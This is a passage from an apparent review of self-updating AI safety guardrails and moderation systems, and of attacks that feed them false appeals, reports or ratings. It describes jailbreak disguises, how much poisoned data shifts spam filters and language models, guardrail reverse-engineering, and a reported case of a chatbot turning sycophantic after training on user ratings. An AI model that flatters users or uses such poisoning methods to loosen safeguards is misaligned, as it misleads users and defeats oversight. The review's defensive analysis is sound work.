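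The most important assumption may be that reports err independently. If they do, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong, five reports will all be wrong only about once in 3,000 times. But ten people who agree to send the same false report produce the same lower bound as ten honest strangers (0.76 with the experiment's settings), and five of them would be enough to pass the test. A misreading of the policy shared by all the reviewers would have the same effect. An operator could count reports from linked accounts as one, or have someone check a new rule against randomly chosen cases before using it.

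Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be delayed, related to each other or systematically wrong. The experiment is good evidence that weighing the number of reports protects against scattered errors. It doesn't test whether the method would work on an operator's actual complaints.

### Storing what to allow along with what to block

A guardrail that learns from attacks may start refusing harmless requests that resemble them. *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by storing each attack with a harmless lookalike. Each entry describes when to block a request and which similar requests to allow. For example, the guardrail might block a request for weapons instructions presented as fiction but allow one about defensive safety procedures.

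When the researchers stopped the system from learning from the pairs, wrong refusals rose from 3.5% to 15.3% on a set of chatbot requests and from 6.3% to 26.2% on a set of agent tasks. They also tested the system on 12 simulated streams, each containing a kind of attack it had not seen before. Learning during the stream clearly improved F1 on 11 of the 12, but wrong refusals also rose on 11 of the 12.

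The tradeoff was clearest for agent tasks that used persuasion to get past the guardrail. The share of harmful tasks that got through fell from 73.9% to 34.5%, while wrong refusals rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. F1 rose from 41% to 73%, but half of the tasks in the stream were harmful. If the same changes applied to the million-request example, the guardrail would catch 394 more harmful requests and wrongly block about 119,000 more permitted ones. The real increase in wrong blocks would probably be much smaller, because the harmless tasks in the test were designed to resemble harmful ones. An operator should still test a learning guardrail on ordinary traffic before trusting an improvement in F1.

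Membrane also used more information than most operators would have. Another language model judged every interaction, and the test data included a harmless counterpart for every attack. An operator that received a harm report would have to write that counterpart itself.

### Looking for mistakes that nobody reported

Some systems try to detect their own gaps without relying on complaints. AdaptiveGuard, by Yang and colleagues, looks for unusual prompts by comparing the internal numbers that a small classifier produces for a new prompt with those for typical safe and unsafe prompts. If the new prompt is farther from both groups than 99% of the training prompts are, the system flags it and fine-tunes a small part of the classifier on it.

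In tests with ten kinds of disguised attack, the system flagged about 96% of the attacks. The classifier typically needed two updates to reach its best performance on a new kind, compared with four for LlamaGuard, a widely used guardrail. After the updates, its F1 on ordinary prompts was still 85%, but this is weak evidence of how rarely it blocks safe prompts, because two-thirds of the ordinary prompts were unsafe. If F1 measures how well the classifier finds unsafe prompts, as is usual, a classifier that blocked every prompt would score about 80% and stop every attack. Yang and colleagues got almost exactly those scores when they fine-tuned the whole classifier.

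All the unusual prompts in the test were attacks, but in real use an odd-looking prompt might be an ordinary question in Zulu or a programmer's encoded file. The published figures imply that the system also flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. At that rate, it would flag about 35,000 of the permitted requests in the million-request example and at most 1,000 harmful ones. If it learned to block everything it flagged, it would train mostly on harmless requests. It could also miss attacks written in normal language. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* points out that harmful content that looks like ordinary traffic may never trigger an update.

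Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice*, instead run a general-purpose classifier on the same conversations as their guardrail, which consists of written rules. If the classifier detects a risk but none of the rules do, the system treats the conversation as a possible gap in the rules. A language model then writes harder versions of the conversation, and the system broadens its rules or adds new ones. It also narrows any rule that blocks harmless versions.

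On 100 conversations about ethics, the system found eight possible gaps, wrote 24 test cases and made five updates. F1 rose from 86% to 93%. This is encouraging, but the test was small, and the system appears to have been scored on the same conversations it used to find the gaps. Broadhurst and colleagues describe the process as needing no human supervision, yet the system undoes an update if F1 falls, and calculating F1 requires correct labels, which an operator would have to obtain. Comparing the rules with the general classifier also can't reveal harm that both miss.

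*Regime-Conditional Verification* gets its labels from an audit of recent items, which begins when the system detects signs of drift in the classifier's internal numbers. The system uses the new labels to update a small layer that corrects the classifier's verdicts. It accepts the update only if, on separate labelled items, recall is no more than 5 percentage points below its pre-drift level and the wrong-block rate is no more than 5 points above its own. With separate limits, a large drop in one kind of error can't hide a large increase in the other, as it could with a minimum F1.

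An update passed in 79 of 100 simulated episodes, usually after about 600 labels, but only 44 of those 79 updates improved recall. In a separate test of the alarm, the new category of content typically made up about 11.5% of traffic by the time the alarm went off. That might be early enough to catch a wave of spam or abuse. But all harmful requests make up only 0.1% of traffic in the million-request example, so an operator with similar traffic would still need harm reports, red-team tests or targeted audits to discover a new threat.

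## Live systems that retrain on what they missed

Since April 2026, the security company Sangfor has used a system called Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG) to update its commercial guardrail. Customers such as banks run the guardrail alongside their own AI models to label each conversation harmful or harmless. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming and colleagues follow the guardrail through six updates, all of which dealt with threats it had missed in customers' live traffic.

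### From a missed harm to a new version

An update starts when Sangfor discovers a kind of harm that the guardrail lets through. The company learns of new jailbreak techniques from customer feedback, its own red-team exercises, research papers and security forums. It learns of new harmful subjects mainly from customers, for example when a bank notices that the guardrail let through requests for help with gambling.

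Sangfor also searches for subjects that nobody has reported. The system represents the meaning of each conversation as a list of numbers and measures its average distance from the ten most similar conversations in the training data. It keeps conversations whose average distance is greater than that of 99% of the training data, groups similar ones, and sends a group to staff once it has at least 30 conversations. Staff decide whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people talk about, or noise. In the million-request example, a new kind of harm would have to make up at least 3% of all harmful requests to produce a group of 30.

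The company's security team must first confirm the failure. It writes a description of the threat, including what doesn't count, and attaches at least 30 examples. For instance, a request is harmful if it helps someone gamble or cheat, but not if it discusses gambling as a social problem.

Language models then write about 4,000 training cases, half of them harmful. For a new subject, every harmless case closely resembles the harmful ones. For dangerous safety advice, for example, a harmful case might say to switch on an exhaust fan during a gas leak, which can ignite the gas, and a harmless one might say to open the windows and leave. For a new jailbreak technique, the models work out the rules of the disguise, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese, and apply them to plain requests from a pool of over 100,000. They disguise harmless requests too, so a guardrail that treated all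 classical Chinese as harmful would get those cases wrong.

Next, the guardrail in use judges every new case eight times. A case counts as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong even once or if its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. SESG keeps all the hard cases and adds some easy ones so that the guardrail doesn't forget what it already does well. On the side that the guardrail handles better, it adds one easy case for every two hard ones. On the other side, it adds one for every four. The original guardrail wrongly flagged most harmless role-play requests, and the published totals imply this training set for the role-play update:

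| | Hard cases kept | Easy cases added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1,104 | 276 | 1,380 |
| Harmful | 570 | 285 | 855 |

The set therefore leans toward harmless cases, where the guardrail made most of its mistakes. Training on all 4,000 cases gave almost the same F1, so the main benefit of this step is a smaller training set. This also saves time in later updates, because SESG retrains the model from the same starting point at every update, using the cases selected in all updates so far.

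SESG releases the new version only if its F1 is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the version scores below 90 on the new threat, the language models write more cases. If it fails in any other way, it gets a second round of training, which focuses on the remaining errors and penalises misses more heavily than wrong blocks. If SESG fails twice, staff take over.

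### What the updates achieved

Between April and June 2026, SESG handled 14 of the 15 new threats that required an update. The exception was an attack in a language with little training text, in which the language models wrote poor examples. This failure is worrying because users of such languages also have more trouble reporting violations and appealing.

A normal update took about 16 hours, including two hours of staff time, whereas Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours per threat. Two of the six updates that Ming and colleagues describe in detail needed the second round of training and took about 24 hours. These figures exclude the time before anyone noticed the threat, which could be much longer. Output increased less than speed did. Staff used to handle three or four threats a month, and SESG handled about seven.

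The original guardrail made opposite mistakes on two of the threats. The counts here follow from the published percentages and the sizes of the test sets:

| Threat | Version | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | Original | 152 of 357 (42.6%) | 71 of 399 (17.8%) |
| Gambling | Retrained | 353 of 357 (98.9%) | 6 of 399 (1.5%) |
| Role-play | Original | 1,227 of 1,260 (97.4%) | 430 of 643 (66.9%) |
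| Role-play | Retrained | 1,231 of 1,260 (97.7%) | 11 of 643 (1.7%) |

The guardrail missed most requests for help with gambling but flagged nearly every role-play request, including ones to play a talking drug or a Roman fire chief ordering an evacuation. Moving a single threshold could not have fixed both problems, because catching more gambling requests required lowering it, while flagging fewer role-play requests required raising it.

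No update lowered the guardrail's F1 by as much as one point on any threat it had already learned. Its scores on six public test sets ended close to where they began or slightly higher.

### How far to trust these results

Sangfor sells the guardrail and employs two of the paper's authors, and the lead author did the research as an intern there. The researchers have released their test sets, so others can check the scores, but they chose the test cases themselves. They took them mostly from live traffic, favoring harmful requests that the guardrail had let through and harmless ones it had wrongly flagged. Choosing cases partly by the old version's mistakes makes that version look worse than it was on ordinary traffic, which exaggerates the improvement.

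Because the test sets are balanced between harmful and harmless requests, they don't show how often a block would be wrong in practice. On the gambling set, only 6 of the retrained guardrail's 359 flags were wrong. But suppose 100 of a million requests ask for help with gambling and 10,000 mention it harmlessly. At the same error rates, the guardrail would catch 99 of the harmful requests and wrongly block 150 harmless ones, so 60% of its blocks would be wrong. The test set had only 399 harmless cases, so the number of wrong blocks could plausibly be from about 60 to 320. The real rate of wrong blocks may be lower, because many of the harmless test cases were deliberately difficult.

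The release rule also allows more false alarms than a score of 95 suggests. A version that caught all 1,260 harmful role-play requests could wrongly flag 132 of the 643 harmless ones (21%) and still score 95, although no released version came close to that rate on the two threats with published error rates. SESG also seems to apply the rule to the same test sets used for the published scores. If so, every released version was bound to score at least 95 on its own threat.

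Ming and colleagues provide more independent evidence by testing the guardrail on three attacks published by other researchers, with F1 scores of 94.0, 97.1 and 92.4. Because the three test sets contain no harmless requests, those scores mean it caught 89%, 94% and 86% of the attack requests. The guardrail had not trained on these attacks, so it had learned more than the particular requests in Sangfor's traffic. But the tests don't measure how many harmless requests it would block, and Ming and colleagues don't report whether complaints or missed harms fell after the updates went live.

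### Threats that don't look unusual

Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard, the guardrail by Yang and colleagues that updates itself when it sees unusual prompts. These are the F1 scores on the six threats:

| Threat | Original guardrail | After SESG's six updates | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.2 | 93.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| Mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 97.0 | 92.5 |
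| Gambling | 52.4 | 98.2 | 86.4 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 70.1 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 99.1 | 18.8 |

AdaptiveGuard failed on dangerous safety advice and false claims about territory because its detector never flagged them. One territorial example is a question about whether hot pot in Chongqing should now use Korean chili paste, given that the city belongs to South Korea. Despite the false premise, it looks like any other question about food. On dangerous safety advice, AdaptiveGuard scored lower than the 82 that a guardrail would get by blocking everything.

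AdaptiveGuard's detector did flag some of the training cases for the other four threats, including gambling, which also involves ordinary language. Ming and colleagues then trained AdaptiveGuard on all the cases SESG had generated, including those the detector hadn't flagged. It still finished 3 to 12 points behind.

SESG's own search compares the meaning of conversations, which should make it better at detecting a new subject discussed in ordinary words. But Ming and colleagues don't say how many of the 15 threats the search found and how many came from customers, so their results are no evidence that an operator could do without harm reports.

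### Why people approve the updates

SESG could start an update automatically once its search found a large enough group of conversations. Ming and colleagues leave that decision to staff because it keeps the examples clean and makes the system hard to poison. Without this check, anyone able to send 30 similar messages might start an update, and the language models would turn those messages into 4,000 training cases. Two hours of staff time seems worth spending to prevent this, although Ming and colleagues didn't test the check with deliberately false reports.

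Staff can also make honest mistakes, and the later steps are unlikely to catch them because they rely on the same description from the security team. Language models write the training cases from that description, and automated checks use it to verify the labels. If the description wrongly treats legitimate research on gambling as prohibited, the models will write cases with that error and the checks will approve them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, makes the more general point that better detection doesn't establish whether the examples used in an update were safe to learn from.

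SESG also has no equivalent process for appeals, because only a missed harm can start an update. The harmless lookalikes can correct wrong blocks on subjects related to a new threat, as they did for role-play, but repeatedly blocking a student's chemistry questions would not trigger an update.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps Uber's AI assistants to their intended tasks. Uber rarely retrains the underlying model and instead edits written lists of what each assistant may and may not do. Confirmed errors in either direction can prompt an investigation, but they never change a live list automatically. A separate program proposes edits to a draft, and a person must approve each version before it goes live. Uber also limits how many examples can come from one source, and it keeps near-duplicates together so that a change prompted by one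 message isn't tested on a copy of it.

Pal and colleagues report that the live system wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate interactions and wrongly allows less than 2% of the ones it should stop. To measure such rates, a stronger language model judges a sample of interactions without seeing the guardrail's decision. People then settle the disagreements and check some of the cases where the two agree. The paper also shows that responding to misses only by forbidding more things can increase wrong blocks. In a benchmark, adding a list of forbidden requests to a refined list of permitted ones cut the share of improper messages that got through from 4.7% to 2.0%, but raised wrong blocks from 3.6% to 8.2%.

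Some systems automate more of the decision. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) describes a document classifier that retrains itself as new documents arrive. A new version can't go live if it does worse than the current one on a golden set or on any category the operator has marked as critical. For a safety classifier, such a test would reliably stop only the kinds of damage its cases cover. An update that taught the classifier to block a harmless subject missing from the golden set could still pass. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a Pinterest system that assesses the quality of new content. People make the release decision in that system, and the paper warns that naive retraining on observed feedback can amplify blind spots.

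### Retraining every day on user reports

The Chinese video platform Kuaishou relies much more directly on its users' reactions. *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the platform's moderation system, KuaiMod, which retrains daily on a few hundred cases. The system provisionally labels videos as violations if they have many reports, a dislike rate above 50% or mostly negative comments, and as acceptable if they are very popular, or well received and never reported. When KuaiMod's verdict contradicts one of these labels, a human reviewer decides.

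When the reviewer confirms KuaiMod's finding that an unpopular video broke no rule, a larger model writes an explanation of what bothered people and why the platform still allows the video. KuaiMod trains on that explanation too, which is a sensible way to keep the system from treating every disliked video as a violation.

In live tests, KuaiMod judged videos with more than five reports, and the platform stopped promoting those KuaiMod considered violations. The rate at which users reported videos fell by 24% in one part of Kuaishou and 19% in another. This is good evidence that users saw fewer videos they objected to, but it doesn't show that KuaiMod correctly identified violations. Reports fall when a platform stops promoting heavily reported videos, whether or not those videos broke a rule. They would probably have fallen even more if the platform had stopped promoting all of them.

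KuaiMod's updates aim to lower the report rate, so that rate is a poor check on whether they hide too many videos. An operator would learn more from a random audit of the hidden videos, or from appeals by the people who uploaded them. The tests measured the effect of the whole system, so they don't show how much the daily retraining contributed.

### Relabelling cases instead of retraining

Lu, Zhang and colleagues compare KuaiMod to common law, where earlier cases guide later decisions, yet KuaiMod has to retrain to learn from a new case. CaseLaw, a system from the social platform Xiaohongshu, looks up earlier cases directly. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, explain how it decides:

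1. A fixed model condenses a post into a short description that quotes the suspicious passages word for word.
2. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000 labelled posts.
3. Each of these cases votes for its own label if the new post is similar enough to it. Cases with subtler signs of harm require a closer match.
4. The label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough to vote, a person decides.

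An earlier paper, *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023), found that using precedents made decisions more accurate in four of five groups, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 points for language models.

New posts and their labels first go into a separate log. Moderators check a sample of each batch and admit the batch to the library only if they agree with at least 95% of the labels. A library of 40,000 cases could still contain 2,000 bad precedents if 5% of its labels were wrong, though each would affect only similar posts and other cases could outvote it.

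When the policy changes, moderators search the library by meaning and by keyword for the affected cases and relabel them. Lu, Li and colleagues simulated this with 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which experts had sorted into four levels of risk. They then introduced four exemptions, including one for factual posts about a single person that don't generalise to a whole sex. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The table shows precision and recall, averaged over the four levels:

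| Method | Before the change: precision / recall | After the change: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |
| Class-RAG (a trained model that also looks up examples) | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |

CaseLaw performed well under the new policy, but the comparison doesn't establish that relabelling works better than retraining. If a fifth of the correct labels changed and nobody retrained the model, one that was right about 77% of the time would drop to about 62%, or slightly higher if some of its answers matched the new labels by chance. The fine-tuned model's scores are close to that. If a fifth of the library changed, moderators would also have to relabel about 8,000 cases, which would take 133 hours at one minute each. Sangfor's staff retrained their guardrail by hand in less time than that, although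 they were responding to a different kind of change.

Lu, Li and colleagues mention collecting cases while the system runs online, but they report no results from live traffic. Even in the test, about 12% of safe posts got a risk label or went to a person for review, which would be far too many to act on automatically on a large platform. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026), which used moderation data from a live service, also found that rules retrieved from past experience can make a system flag harmless content.

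CaseLaw's performance depends heavily on the mix of cases in its library. With 40,000 varied cases spread evenly over the four labels, its average F1 was 83.8%. This fell to 69.3% when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, and to 69.5% when three-quarters of the cases had a near-duplicate in the library. A library built from complaints would tend to have both problems, because some harms attract many more reports than others and a single event can bring hundreds of reports about similar posts. The operator would therefore have to remove near-duplicates and find more examples of the rarer labels before relying on the votes.

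## Attempts to move filters with false feedback

Statistical corrections work well for honest mistakes, which are scattered and happen at a rate the operator can measure. But some people send false appeals, reports or ratings to shift a classifier's decisions or to hurt someone. This feedback is harder to correct for because the senders choose which cases to lie about and can all push in the same direction.

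### When a false appeal pays

An abuser has a reason to appeal when

qG > c,

where q is the chance of success, G the gain from winning and c the cost of appealing. Suppose a scammer would earn $1 from a restored post, an appeal costs 10 cents in time and accounts, and reviewers wrongly grant 5% of unjustified appeals. The appeal is worth 5 cents on average, so it isn't worth filing. But if the operator also trains its classifier on the verdict, the next version may let through more of the scammer's posts. If those would bring in another $2, the appeal is worth 5% of $3, or 15 cents, and it pays. An operator that learns from appeals therefore attracts some false ones that it would not otherwise get.

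Abusers can have four different aims:

| Aim | Typical false feedback | What changes if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Get their own item or account restored | An appeal | One decision |
| Loosen the filter for everyone | Many appeals or "not spam" votes | The training data or the threshold |
| Get an innocent target removed | Many harm reports | One decision, or the training data |
| Find out where the boundary lies | Appeals against test items, to see the verdicts | Nothing at first, but evasion becomes easier |

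*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) separates attacks that alter the training data from those that only exploit mistakes a classifier already makes. It also separates attacks that cause misses from attacks that cause false positives, but an abuser may cause false positives to get misses. If a spam filter hides enough legitimate email, its users will probably switch it off and see the spam as well. Similarly, the operator of a safety classifier might respond to a wave of wrong blocks by raising its threshold.

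### Campaigns against email filters

The best-documented attempts to loosen a filter come from email, where a "not spam" vote works much like an appeal. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of votes at a large email provider. Spammers used hijacked user accounts to vote "not spam" on their own messages, which let them keep sending from the same addresses for longer. The researchers' detection method found 1.1 million accounts that might have taken part.

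The method wrongly flagged only 0.17% of honest accounts, but at that rate it would flag 170,000 of every 100 million. An operator could reasonably ignore the votes of flagged accounts, but suspending all those accounts would punish many innocent users, including the spammers' victims.

Gmail faced similar campaigns. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes groups of advanced spammers who reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018. The account is good evidence that spammers try this, but it doesn't show how often they succeed, because Bursztein doesn't report how many votes were involved or whether more spam reached inboxes as a result.

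### False reports against innocent people

Abusers also use reports to get other people's content removed. In December 2021, Meta announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam that falsely reported activists and other critics of the government. Gleicher (2021) writes in *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report* that the network sent hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against its targets. The network relied mainly on real people's accounts and their duplicates, so a search for fake accounts would have missed much of it. The announcement doesn't give the number of targets who lost their accounts.

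The motive for false feedback isn't always political. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) cites a case study of the Chinese platform Weibo, where fans of celebrities publicly organised to report posts that criticised their idols. Bursztein describes a black-market post about using Google to eliminate a competitor, and a group from the forum 4chan that left thousands of one-star ratings for the news channel CNN's app. Some attackers give fake likes to legitimate content, hoping the platform will punish its owner for buying them.

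Coordinated reports can still be accurate, however. *Cleaning Up the Streets* also cites a study of Taylor Swift fans who correctly reported pornographic deepfakes of the singer on X. An operator that discarded every sudden burst of similar reports would have ignored their reports.

False reports may also be a small part of the total. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) compared the number of reports each Yahoo Answers user sent with the number that human inspectors upheld. The two were strongly correlated, and the researchers concluded that users in general were not exploiting the system. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correlation would be perfect even if inspectors rejected exactly half of each user's reports. The correlation also describes typical users, and a small organised group can do a lot of damage without changing the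 overall pattern.

Very little is public about organised false appeals. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) has sections on fraud, influence operations, terrorism, spyware and misuse of AI, but none on false appeals or mass reporting. Meta's *Security* page lists a total of more than 200 networks removed since 2017, but that total combines mass reporting with espionage and other operations. False appeals could still be common, because reviewers would take the failed ones for ordinary unjustified appeals and the successful ones for corrected mistakes.

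### How much bad feedback is enough

Experiments can show how far a given amount of bad data moves a classifier, because the researchers know which data are bad. Barreno and colleagues tested SpamBayes, a filter that learns which words are typical of spam. They trained it on about 1,000 emails, of which about ten (1%) were attack messages designed to make ordinary words look suspicious. The filter recognised 97% of legitimate emails before the attack. Afterwards it recognised 66% or 47%, depending on the attack, and only 4.6% in a theoretical worst case. *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008) describes a targeted version that could stop a particular email from reaching its recipient 90% of the time.

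An operator that learns from harm reports could miss an attack like this one. Every attack message was correctly labeled "spam", so a reviewer who checked the labels would have found nothing wrong. The filter also caught more spam after the attack, up from 80% to at least 98%, so an operator that tracked only missed spam would have considered the update a large improvement.

SpamBayes is a simple filter, and a modern one may be harder to move. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes how the security company Kaspersky attacked its own neural network, which quarantines suspicious email. About 5% of the training data had to be bad before the network showed a strong tendency to quarantine one chosen company's emails. With 100 million training emails, an attacker would need 5 million bad ones, and Kaspersky expects its monitoring would detect them. A variant of the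 attack that took effect only under particular conditions needed just 0.1% of the training data to be bad.

In both Kaspersky attacks, precision and recall barely changed because the chosen company sent only a small part of all email, and because the researchers had put the same share of bad data into the test set as into the training set. A network that had learned the false pattern was therefore scored as correct on those test cases. An operator that draws its test cases from user feedback could make the same mistake, which is one reason to keep a separate golden set.

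*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that corrupting about 1% of the training data in a rapid-response system for AI safety classifiers could cause very large errors in either direction.

Other researchers have tried to corrupt language models through user ratings, which *AI Integrity* (2026) lists as a way to attack a model without access to the company's internal systems. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested this on small open models with simulated ratings. In one test, the model had to choose between a true and a false statement about financial news. It chose the false one 34% of the time before the attack and 73% after training on 100 malicious ratings mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. They conclude that the number of bad ratings matters more than their share. If so, a company with a lot of honest feedback would not be much safer than one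 with little.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, only 16% of its answers contained the false information. Insecure code was easier to encourage and appeared in 60% of open-ended answers after 200 malicious ratings out of 2,000. With a second training method, the effect on multiple-choice questions about made-up facts was about 11%, compared with 65% for the first. This difference suggests that the choice of training method matters a lot, although Hillel and colleagues call the two results comparable.

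Other results vary just as widely. *SAFER* (2025) cites studies in which 0.5% bad preference data, or 0.3% reversed labels, was enough to manipulate a model. But in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% bad data produced the attacker's chosen behaviour only 30% of the time in one model and 7% in another. The difference may depend partly on what the attacker can change. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who can only add data may need a great deal of it, while one who can reverse carefully chosen existing labels needs to reverse only a few. Ordinary users can add ratings but can't alter other people's, so they would probably need more bad data than the lowest percentages suggest.

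These percentages are shares of the operator's training data, and appeals can be a very small dataset. In the million-request example, honest users file 100 successful appeals. If an abuser filed 240 false appeals and reviewers wrongly granted 5% of them, the operator would get 12 bad labels along with the 100 good ones. Bad labels would make up about 11% of the training data if the operator retrained only on successful appeals, but about 0.01% if it mixed those appeals with 100,000 labels from other sources.

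### When honest ratings loosen a model

User feedback can push a system in a harmful direction even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI saw the problem by April 27, changed the model's instructions that night and began a rollback the next day that took about 24 hours.

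In its first explanation, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a new reward to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it did not publish a test of each change alone, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all.

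OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision. The user test was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on both.

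GPT-4o is not a safety classifier, but ratings would bias a classifier trained on them even more strongly. Users have a reason to press thumbs-down when the classifier blocks them, even if the block was right, and thumbs-up when they get a harmful answer they wanted. The ratings would therefore favour blocking less even if everyone rated honestly.

### Limiting each reporter's influence

Bursztein suggests limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving each further example less weight, to stop a few people from supplying much of the training data. The table shows how much 1,000 false reports would count under a cap of five per account, and under a decaying weight where an account's second report counts as 1/2, its third as 1/3, and so on.

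| Accounts used | No limit | Cap of 5 | Decaying weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 500 | 293 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Both methods work very well against one angry person but fail against someone with 1,000 accounts. Bursztein notes that limits of this kind have helped create a market in accounts and internet addresses. Meta's August 2026 report describes an operation in Pakistan that mass-produced about 575,000 accounts, probably to store them until they looked old enough to be useful. Kaspersky's researchers also warn that an attacker can avoid a limit on each source by spreading messages over many hijacked computers.

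Limits also reduce the influence of the most useful reporters. If an organisation such as digiQ, whose reports Appeals Centre Europe mostly upheld, sent 50 valid reports, those reports would count as 5 under the cap and 4.5 under the decaying weight. The operator can avoid part of this problem by reviewing every report and limiting only each account's effect on training.

### Trusting some reporters more than others

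Another approach is to give more weight to people who have been right before. A simple trust score is

(s + 1) / (s + r + 2),

where s is the number of a person's reports that reviewers upheld and r the number they rejected. A newcomer starts at 0.5, and someone with 18 reports upheld and 2 rejected has a score of 0.86.

Yahoo Answers introduced a reputation system in 2007, when a few users were posting most of the abusive content. According to O'Reilly's *Case Study*, the system was meant to identify those users, protect honest ones and reduce staff workload. It weighed the reputations of both the reporter and the person reported, according to Small Business SEM's *Yahoo Answers Expands Community Moderation*. Yahoo gave trusted reporters more influence without telling them. Secrecy makes trusted accounts harder to find and buy, but it also prevents people with undeservedly low scores from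 objecting.

Reputation is less useful for appeals, because most people appeal too rarely to build up a record. Reputation scores can also make reviewers' mistakes worse. If reviewers often misjudge posts in a Maghrebi Arabic dialect, they will reject valid reports from its speakers, which will lower those speakers' scores and make their later reports count for less. An abuser can earn a good score by sending accurate reports about trivial things, or take over an account that already has one.

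### Checking reports before acting on them

Bursztein's main advice about false reports is to avoid linking feedback directly to punishment. The operator should first check whether the feedback is genuine and combine it with other evidence. The same principle applies to training, and the Uber system that Pal and colleagues describe follows it. Such a check makes a successful appeal less likely to earn the scammer the extra $2.

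Investigating reports takes time, and harmful content may stay up in the meantime. *A Collusion-Resistant Automation Scheme for Social Moderation Systems* estimates that if users reported 1% of the photos uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr, its moderators would have about 43,200 reports to handle each day. At one minute per report, that is 720 hours of work, or 90 people working eight-hour shifts.

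Operators can reduce the work by checking suspicious patterns first. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends tracking how quickly each source submits feedback and whether the mix of ratings suddenly changes. Its example is a 400% jump in five-star ratings for one tool from a single region. Feedback that arrives at fixed intervals probably comes from a script. A sudden burst is more ambiguous because a real event can cause one, as a football match did at Appeals Centre Europe.

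A more technical check measures how each new example affects the classifier. Barreno and colleagues trained SpamBayes with and without each new email and rejected the email if it made the filter noticeably worse on messages with known labels. This caught every message in the broad attacks and brought the share of legitimate emails recognised back up to 95%. It caught only 7% to 25% of the messages in the targeted attacks, because a change in how the filter classifies one future email rarely shows up on a general test.

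The method also rejected about 3% of harmless training messages and made training about 100 times slower. Barreno and colleagues identify another risk, which may matter more for safety classifiers. A correct report of a new kind of spam may appear to harm the filter because it conflicts with older examples. The most valuable harm reports contradict what the classifier has learned, so an automatic screen might reject them.

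Comparing a new version with the old one on current traffic can reveal attacks that individual checks miss. Kaspersky's researchers developed a statistical test that compares the two versions' scores on legitimate email. It detected most of their attacks, but not one designed to take effect a year later, which a shadow test before release would also fail to detect.

### Revealing less and asking for more

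Senders can learn something about where a filter's boundary lies from every verdict on an appeal. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) found that outsiders with modest resources can closely approximate a guardrail's policy by observing its decisions. Bursztein recommends giving as little feedback as possible, as late as possible, and never revealing confidence scores. The 2025 paper adds that operators can watch for probing patterns and change their policies over time, although frequent changes would also make the rules harder for honest users to follow.

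Vague or late answers also make honest appeals worse, because people who don't know which rule they're accused of breaking can't explain why it doesn't apply. People can't appeal at all if the operator hides that a safeguard acted, as Anthropic at first did with some of Fable 5's safeguards. A reasonable compromise is to name the rule and the item that triggered the block but keep the score and threshold secret. That still gives a patient abuser one correct label per attempt, so the operator also has to limit attempts.

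Operators can also make each appeal take more effort. Suppose winning is worth $1 to both an honest user and an abuser, and reviewers grant 80% of justified appeals and 5% of unjustified ones. Requiring effort worth between 5 and 80 cents would then deter only the abuser. The r/pics form probably worked partly for this reason.

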